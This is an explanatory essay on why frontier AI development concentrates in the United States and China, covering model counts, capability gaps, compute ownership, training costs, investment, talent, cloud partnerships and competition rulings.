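# Why frontier AI development concentrates in the United States and China: regulation, industrial policy and corporate power

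## Where frontier AI is built and what national control over it means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which write, program, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer. Nearly all frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near that level, have their headquarters in the United States or China. A government can question, fund, restrain or obstruct a company on its own territory far more easily than one abroad, so the US and Chinese governments have influence over frontier AI that the French, Indian and South Korean governments lack.

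People disagree about why frontier AI development concentrates in the United States and China. Some blame strict regulation elsewhere, above all in the European Union. Others point to state support, or to the cost of training and the small number of companies that own the necessary machines. Any explanation has to fit the facts about who builds what, and these are easy to misread because several of the standard figures have similar names but measure different things.

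### Counting models

The usual count of notable AI models by country comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). For 2025, it lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each, so Europe had two in total.

The research group Epoch AI selects "notable" models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a complete count. A model is assigned to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model from an international team can be counted under two countries. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models, so totals for past years in the 2026 edition, which uses a copy of the list from February 12, 2026, may not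 match those in the previous edition. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses a different Epoch AI list, which includes every model whose training took more than 10²³ operations (costing at least some hundreds of thousands of dollars) and assigns each to the country where the main organization behind it is located. If one source gives 50 American models and another gives a different number, the usual reason is a different list, date or assignment rule.

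The national totals largely reflect the output of a few firms. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. LG AI Research produced four of South Korea's five, so a decision by that one company could have taken the country out of third place.

### How far apart the best American and Chinese models are

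Many notable models were never near the frontier, where the pattern is starker. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

A much-quoted figure gives a different impression. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, and the gap had "effectively closed". The number comes from Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing models and the votes yield a rating like those in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stood at 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview at 1,464, a difference of 39 points, and 39 is 2.7% of 1,464. But only differences carry meaning on such a scale, since its zero is arbitrary. Had the ratings started a thousand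 points lower, the same gap would have come to 8.4%. The standard chess formula gives a better reading. The chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

or 56 votes in 100. That is a small lead, though larger than in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came within five points of the top American model. It is also a lead in pleasing voters, and Stanford HAI passes on the criticism that developers can tune their models to the platform.

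Newer measures of the gap differ widely. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence of about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), reports that by early December the testing company Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on its index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, in twelfth place. 祁 also gives much of the explanation for the difference. In late October Artificial Analysis had revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the old version. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer because what matters now is whether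 a model can work alone for a long time on a hard task.

American government tests support the same conclusion. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared a leading Chinese model with American ones in July. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test that asks a model to rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The gap is much wider on hard, private tests than on public ones that every leading model has almost mastered.

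For that reason, a lag in months seems a safer measure than a percentage. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI is an American agency and hardly neutral, but its results are close to Epoch AI's seven-month average. It is too early to tell whether the December scores mean that the lag has since grown.

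### Where the computing power is

Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, gets so much attention because developers need so much of it. The compute used for the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study with contributors from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Since chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

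Epoch AI has published three sets of national shares, which differ because they count chips in different ways. The count for May 2025 adds up the performance of known clusters (groups of chips working together) in each country. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them, wherever the chips are. The newest estimate, from October 2026, appears in *Geopolitics of AI* and uses customs records and domestic production data to work out where chips ended up.

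| What Epoch AI counted | United States | China | What the figure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | clusters that nobody has reported |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | over 70%, held by five companies | just over 5% | smuggled chips; capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| Chips by final destination since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | who uses the chips after they arrive |

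Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between the 5% and 10% estimates of China's share of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Five percent of the world's stock is somewhat under 900,000, so a rough sum using the median brings China's total to about 1.5 million, or 9%.

The 15% figure is harder to reconcile with the others. It is older, and Epoch AI finds that the Chinese share of ownership has fallen over time. It also includes only clusters that outsiders have identified. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese cluster totals as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and estimates the total in two ways, by counting every chip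 that China could have obtained and by calculating how much compute it takes to train and serve the country's models.

Some comparisons use electrical power instead, which makes China look stronger than it is because they ignore differences in computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI roughly estimated that a site Microsoft and OpenAI planned near Atlanta, with newer Nvidia chips, would hold 680,000 on 700 megawatts, about twice as many per megawatt.

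None of the figures in the table show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their compute and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. Chinese developers also rent compute, and Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally allow them to use data centers outside China, with some restrictions. A Chinese model trained in a rented foreign data center would not count toward China's share on any of the three measures.

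### Four handles of control

National control over frontier AI, then, is best assessed separately for each possible source of control: the developer's legal seat, data centers on national soil, the chip supply chain, and access to the national market.

A country has the most direct control over developers that have their legal seat and leadership there, because its law governs them. As their home state, it can impose duties before a model exists, demand documents, block a sale or summon the managers. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China is home to Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. Few other countries have such developers. France has Mistral, whose best model scored 1,416 on Arena in March 2026, just behind DeepSeek's at 1,424. Britain has the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, but the parent company is American, and Stanford HAI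 lists DeepMind's models under Google.

Data centers are large, immobile and use a lot of electricity, so the government where one is located can refuse a permit, inspect the building or cut the power. The United States also has most of this kind of control, but other countries can gain some by hosting data centers, which American companies often build abroad. Abu Dhabi has plans for a five-gigawatt campus that the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with American partners. The Emirates would govern the site, but the American partners would still answer to the US government.

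No country controls the whole chip supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The United States exerts power over the supply chain through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, technology or services to foreign countries or persons. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that American leverage has grown now that chip production limits how fast anyone can build. China is weakest in chip production, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling estimates show that some chips still get past the American controls.

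Control over market access is the only leverage that every country with customers has, and its strength depends on how much revenue a developer would lose by leaving. The European Union relies on it most. It has few frontier developers, but its AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models there, meaning models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A company may adopt these rules worldwide to avoid running two versions, which scholars call the Brussels effect. It may also move its headquarters or its work to a country with lighter rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. A government can use market access to keep out a finished model, but not to make anyone train one.

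Open-weight models weaken several of these forms of control. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so others can run the models on their own machines. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the parameters and running them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. Beijing could not have prevented that test after the release, and no government can recall the copies, though the home state keeps its influence over the next model.

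Governments that speak of sovereign AI want capacity they can keep using and directing without another state's permission. The United States comes closest to that standard, though it still depends on Taiwan for chip manufacturing. China has its own AI developers, data centers on its territory and a very large market, but not enough chips. Most other countries have only their domestic markets and whatever data centers they can attract.

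### Three explanations to keep apart

The word "policy" is too broad for arguments about how this distribution arose. Here, regulation means binding duties on those who develop or deploy AI. Industrial policy means state action to build up an industry, through subsidies, public investment, procurement, permits or trade protection. Corporate concentration means a market in which a few companies control the chips, cloud services and access to customers that newcomers need. It can arise without any government intending it. It can also affect the law, and when regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage and against the public interest, this is called regulatory capture.

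Governments bundle duties with support, so the two are easy to confuse when comparing countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole portfolios of official measures and records legal force separately, because detailed voluntary guidance can cover the same ground as a statute but carry no penalty. Funding is also hard to compare. American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's, but Lynch (2026) cautions in *Inside the AI Index* that the comparison probably understates Chinese capital, much of which comes through state funds.

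Export controls belong under neither heading, since they restrict what foreigners may have, but they can act like industrial policy for the other side by helping its companies, as a subsidy might. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after the United States tightened its rules on Nvidia's H20 chip and official sales to China paused.

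Model counts alone cannot establish which explanation is right. France and the United Kingdom each had one notable model in 2025, although France is under the AI Act and the United Kingdom has no such act and leaves AI to existing sectoral regulators.

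## How training costs, capital and skilled people favour a few places

The cost of training could hold back frontier AI development in both France and the United Kingdom, whatever their laws. Developers must spend a great deal of money on a frontier model before anyone pays to use it, and American companies have attracted most of the available private investment. High costs explain why there are few frontier developers, but where they are located has more to do with where investors and experienced researchers already are.

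### A large bill before the first customer

A developer has to rent or buy chips, hire researchers and pay for data and electricity long before it has a product. Economists call this a fixed cost because it is the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million later use the model. Serving those users costs extra because every answer takes compute.

Suppose that training costs *F*, that each customer pays *p* a year and costs *c* a year to serve, and that the model stays on sale for one year. The developer breaks even with

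$$N = \frac{F}{p - c}$$

customers. If training costs $1 billion and each customer leaves $100 after serving costs, that means 10 million customers. A rival with one million customers has the same training bill and must recover $1,000 from each of them. It can charge more, train a weaker model, or find investors who will carry the loss until it grows.

Revenue then pays for the next model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

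By the summer, annualized revenue had reached $65 billion at Anthropic and more than $40 billion at OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The two figures are not quite comparable because, when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole payment and OpenAI counts only its own share, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*. Any accounting difference is much smaller than the two companies' lead over other specialized model developers, all of which had annualized revenue below $1 billion in late 2025.

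Until revenue catches up, investors have to cover the losses. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, expenses were two to three times revenue, and compute cost more than everything else combined. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used the company's own optimistic projection for 2025, an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. By August 2026 Anthropic expected a profitable third quarter, at least by its own accounting method. A newcomer would still have to run losses for years while competing with a company that may no longer need to run them.

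Rising costs do not automatically reduce the number of developers, however. A market can support roughly as many developers as its total revenue can fund after serving costs, so if revenue grows as fast as training costs, that number stays the same. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. That would support quite a few developers if OpenAI and Anthropic did not collect so much of it.

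### How fast the bill has grown

The cost of training a frontier AI model has grown an estimated 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey article on national AI capability. Both estimates cover only the final training run, counting energy and the cost of the chips spread over their useful life. They are a better guide to past growth than to current growth, because much of this work goes back to a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as how long they train a model. If the 2.4-fold trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, compared with hundreds of millions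 for the models of 2026.

To see what such growth means, take a run that costs $1 billion and let the cost grow 2.5-fold a year. Three years later, in billions of dollars, it is

$$1 \times 2.5^3 \approx 15.6$$

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the cost doubles every year, it reaches $8 billion, and if it grows 3.5-fold every year, it reaches $43 billion. At 2.5-fold growth, a company that trained a new model every year would spend about $25 billion on its four models. I would treat these figures as an illustration rather than a forecast, since shortages of power, capital or data could slow the growth at any point.

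Newer figures cover all spending on compute, including experiments and service to customers, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a single training run. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending has tripled annually while Anthropic's has quadrupled. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion, including infrastructure, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's $16.3 billion compute bill for 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and serving customers.

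### Who can pay it

Few countries attract enough private investment to pay for a training run like the $15.6 billion one in the example. The table compares that cost with private investment in AI companies in 2025, as counted by Stanford HAI.

| Place | Private AI investment, 2025 | The $15.6 billion run as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 5% |
| California alone | $218 billion | 7% |
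| Europe | $20.9 billion | 75% |
| China | $12.4 billion | 126% |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 264% |
| France | $4.4 billion | 355% |

In 2025, the American company OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round, nearly twice what all European AI companies raised that year. Another American company, Anthropic, raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

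Europe has plenty of AI start-ups. In 2025, 639 European AI companies received their first funding, about a third as many as in the United States, but Europe's total investment was a fourteenth of America's. Most of the gap therefore comes from Europe's smaller investments. Only 28 of the 5,505 investments that Stanford HAI counted worldwide exceeded $1 billion.

Large venture funds are also concentrated in the United States, which has 137 above $1 billion, compared with 11 in Europe. A venture fund spreads risk by putting only a fraction of its money into any one company, so a $200 million fund cannot lead a $1 billion round. European founders who need that much usually must turn to American investors or large corporations. Bankruptcy law and the division of Europe into national markets may help explain why European funds stay small.

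China fits this account less well, because it attracted less private AI investment than Europe in 2025 yet produced 30 notable models to Europe's two. Part of the explanation is that the private investment totals leave out Chinese state money. They also leave out what large companies can spend on models from their other businesses, which gives them an alternative to venture capital. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists cloud services and advertising among the ways Chinese AI companies earn money indirectly from their models.

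Direct government spending explains little of the American lead. Stanford HAI puts public AI contracts and grants in the United States at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, equal to 7% of private investment in 2025 alone. But private investment is partly a result of success. Investors put money into OpenAI and Anthropic because they already had leading models and fast-growing revenue, so the 2025 totals overstate how much capital helped create the lead.

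### Why people and money gather in the same places

Europe has many AI researchers, so a shortage of them does not explain its position either. Stanford HAI's data cover people outside China who have produced visible AI work, such as research papers, datasets or models. In 2025 the United States had 220,520 of them, Germany 48,520, the United Kingdom 34,370 and France 18,820. The ten European countries in the data had about 165,000 in total, three-quarters of the American number. Switzerland had 110 per 100,000 inhabitants and the United States 65.

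Private AI investment is just as unevenly spread within the United States. California received more than 75% of it, while more than half of the states received less than $100 million each. Companies in Ohio and California share the same federal law, currency and home market, so national conditions cannot explain the difference.

Founders, staff and investors probably cluster in a few places because each group makes a place more useful to the others. Founders need people who have already run very large training jobs, and only a handful of companies have given anyone that experience. Engineers can risk joining a start-up if several other employers nearby would hire them if it failed. Investors find it easier to judge and advise companies they can visit. Each successful company also leaves former employees with the money and reputation to start another. In 2025, for example, Mira Murati and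 other former OpenAI researchers raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in its first funding round, which valued the company at $12 billion.

Companies with enough money can hire some of the people who have frontier developers' know-how, although Woodward and Rogoyski argue that money alone does not buy the know-how these developers have accumulated. Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion in license fees in a deal that also brought it key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI coding tools. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay. Established developers can afford this because they have few employees relative to their revenue. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated annual revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest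 public companies.

According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Arrivals still exceed departures, so Woodward and Rogoyski go further than the data when they take this fall as a sign that the country is vulnerable to losing talent. But the net gain, which Stanford HAI reports as a twelve-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

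No other country in the data has taken over as the main destination. The United Kingdom came second in 2025 with a net gain of about 5, Germany and Canada lost more people than they gained, and India had the largest net loss, at about 17. Since more than 220,000 AI authors and inventors already live in the United States, even a complete stop in arrivals would take years to change where most of them work. The loss of arrivals would matter sooner if it included the few people able to lead a frontier training run, but these totals cannot show whether it does.

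### What cheaper training would change

The cost explanation is much weaker if training is cheaper than outsiders believe. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more to recent capability gains than growth in compute, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan can see the actual numbers. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

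Performing 10²⁶ operations could cost roughly $140 million, far below the $1 billion in the worked example. This estimate assumes that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and so needs about 70 million hours, and that it rents for $2 an hour.

The figure may not cover the most expensive models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, relays Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and feedback. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" models could still exclude the largest, such as Mythos and Fable.

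Even so, $140 million is less than 2% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other training runs. A rival that wants to keep up has to pay for the research that finds better algorithms, as well as the final training run that uses them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

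Better algorithms help followers most when they want to match an existing model. An older estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, was that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, found faster progress, which Epoch AI puts at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each level with the least compute, and suggests 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

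If algorithms improve sixfold a year and everyone gets the benefit at once, a developer that spends a flat $1 billion a year increases its effective compute sixfold annually. A leader that starts at the same spending but raises it 2.5-fold a year increases its effective compute 15-fold annually. After three years the follower has improved 216-fold, slightly less than the 225-fold the leader achieved in two. The follower is therefore about one year behind, and pays $1 billion for its latest model while the leader pays $15.6 billion. If algorithms improved 16-fold a year, the lag would be about nine months.

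Cheaper training would therefore allow many more companies, and more countries, to build a model close to the frontier, but they would still trail a leader that has the same algorithms and more money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that companies keep spending more on compute even though its cost is falling steeply, because usage is growing even faster.

It is less clear whether a company can earn enough to stay in business with models a year behind the frontier. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, although Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of just seven months. But customers do not always want the best model. Willison cites July 2026 billing data from Ramp, which issues business credit cards. Of the money Ramp's customers spent with Anthropic, 28% went to Opus 4.8 and only 8% to Fable 5,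 which is more capable and more expensive.

Concentration also depends on how quickly new methods spread. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These improvements were available to anyone, though the tests were tiny by frontier standards. The leading developers now keep much more of their work secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If he is right and the methods stay secret, a developer trying to catch up would need to hire people who know them.

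## How cloud and chip companies shape who can train and who writes the rules

A developer with enough money, staff and know-how still needs chips, which few companies supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and five American companies own most of the finished chips. Developers in other countries therefore depend on suppliers that their governments do not control.

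### From the chip design to the data center

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, though Nvidia doesn't manufacture them itself. Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centers, account for much of the rest, by Epoch AI's count.

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips other firms design. Its share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research put it at 75% in the third quarter, with Samsung second at 6.4%. Both figures include chips for phones and other devices, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Google and Amazon can avoid Nvidia's prices by designing their own chips, but they still need TSMC to make them. Counterpoint also reports that demand for advanced chips continued to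 exceed supply and that higher prices added to foundries' revenue. When chips are scarce, a company that can commit to huge orders years ahead has an advantage over a newcomer.

Many of the chips go to hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

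Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer has sold, using revenue, prices and company statements, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that revenue among them and checks the result against each company's capital spending. For 2025, it assigns 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. Adding Oracle brings the total to over 55%.

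The hyperscalers account for 55% of Nvidia's sales but 71% of all compute because they also have chips that Nvidia didn't make. If Nvidia provides 60% of the world's compute, the hyperscalers' part of that is roughly 33 percentage points. Most of the other 38 points come from Google's and Amazon's own chips, which Epoch AI assigns entirely to those two companies. Some come from AMD, a smaller American chip designer that sells mostly to Meta and Microsoft.

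The estimate does not cover every owner, and it compares chips by their peak speed, which may differ from their speed in practice. It is also weak evidence of whether other companies are losing access. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate held from early 2024 to the end of 2025, the total grew about eightfold, the hyperscalers' holdings about ninefold and everyone else's about sixfold. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers, so the rise in concentration may not last.

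The hyperscalers rent many of these chips to developers. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating stock of chips at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the stock between them. So there is plenty of compute outside the leading developers, but a newcomer usually has to rent it from a company that also builds models or has invested in another developer.

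### Trading shares for computing power

Large cloud companies have cash and data centers, and AI developers have models that customers want. In a typical deal, the cloud company buys a stake in the developer, and the developer agrees to rent computing capacity from it. The cloud company often also sells the developer's models to its own customers.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud. For its $10 billion, the investor gets a stake in the developer and $8 billion in new revenue, less the cost of providing the service. A venture fund could buy the same stake for $10 billion but would get no revenue from the developer's cloud spending. The cloud company can therefore afford to pay more for the shares, which helps explain why so much of the largest developers' funding has come from large cloud companies.

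Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and became its exclusive cloud provider. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft's annual accounts show $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's own revenue. OpenAI owed Microsoft another $6 billion at year-end.

OpenAI has gradually loosened its ties to Microsoft. In April 2026 the two companies changed their agreement to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud, although OpenAI (2026) still calls Microsoft its primary cloud partner. Microsoft kept its 27% stake and a license to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Amazon has since completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake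 of roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft paid about $13 billion for its much larger stake because it invested when OpenAI was worth far less.

Anthropic has relied on the hyperscalers Google and Amazon from early on. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, $10 billion immediately and the rest if Anthropic met milestones, according to Fortune (2026). The next month Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round that included $15 billion from hyperscalers, $5 billion of it from Amazon. It also listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and five from Google and the chip company Broadcom. By comparison, all the data centers that OpenAI rented at the end of 2025 totaled 1.9 gigawatts.

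These investments have not given Amazon or Google formal control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported the stakes the two companies were projected to hold after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Their shares generally carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, a company set up by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect most of the board.

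Commercial dependence is harder to limit. Customers who bought through cloud companies' marketplaces provided about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the filing, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". If one of them raised its fees or gave its own models a better place in the catalog, it would quickly hurt Anthropic's business, whoever held the votes.

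Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute and holds $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Together, the cash and the proceeds would cover about a quarter of the commitments, and the rest has to come from future revenue or new investors.

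Cloud companies also depend on the AI developers they supply. A company that builds data centers for Anthropic would have many idle machines if Anthropic went elsewhere, as it has shown it can. Besides Amazon and Google, Anthropic rents from Microsoft and its competitor xAI, whose entire Colossus 1 data center it took over in 2026 in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Having several suppliers somewhat eases the concern that one company could have too much power over Anthropic, but it does less to reassure other governments because all four suppliers are American.

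### What competition authorities concluded

Merger law normally applies when one company gains control of another. This test is poorly suited to a minority stake combined with a cloud contract. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also act when a buyer gains "material influence" over a company's policy, which is a lower bar than control. It examined several such deals.

| Deal | CMA decision | Reason |
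|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and the start-up Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but cleared | Microsoft had hired most of the team and licensed its technology, but competition would not suffer substantially |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: no merger investigation | Anthropic's British sales and market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: no merger investigation | Google had not gained material influence |
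| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: no merger investigation | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not moved on to control |

The European Commission decided in 2024 that it could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control.

In these decisions, the CMA judged the effect on competition only in the Inflection case. In the others it considered only whether merger law applied, and in Amazon's case the answer depended on Anthropic's low sales in Britain at the time. The decisions therefore do not amount to approval of the partnerships. They also came before Google's $40 billion commitment to Anthropic and Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI.

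In the United States, staff at the Federal Trade Commission studied the same three partnerships without having to decide whether they were mergers. In a January 2025 report, they warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled staff, raise the cost of switching to another cloud, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. They did not find that anyone had broken the law.

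### How DeepMind stayed in London and became American

An outright purchase can shift control of an AI company to another country without moving its laboratories. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, which gave a California company control over DeepMind's budget, chips and products. DeepMind's researchers stayed in London and produced some of the best-known AI systems of the next decade, including AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

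DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and Google turned them down in 2021. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind took charge of the combined unit. A Londoner now runs much of Google's AI work, but his employer is subject first to American law. The British government can regulate what happens in the London offices, but it has little say over where Google trains its models or whether the company moves a project to California.

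Britain also benefited from Google's ownership of DeepMind, which gave the laboratory money and computing power that British investors probably would not have provided. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Google's parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind also gained access to the largest stock of AI chips in the world. Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind used slightly under half of what Google had in operation. That would be a little under two million H100-equivalents, roughly the same as OpenAI.

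Since 2022, the National Security and Investment Act has required buyers to notify the British government before they take more than 25% of a company that works on AI in Britain, and ministers can block the purchase. They could stop a future company like DeepMind from being sold abroad, but would then have to find a domestic funder for its chips to keep it from falling behind.

### Why the same rule costs a small company more

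Regulation also tends to take a larger share of a smaller company's budget. Like the cost of training, much of the cost of compliance is fixed, including documentation, audits and legal advice. If a rule cost every developer €2 million a year, it would take 0.2% of a €1 billion budget and 20% of a €10 million one. The smaller company might otherwise have spent that money on a dozen or more engineers.

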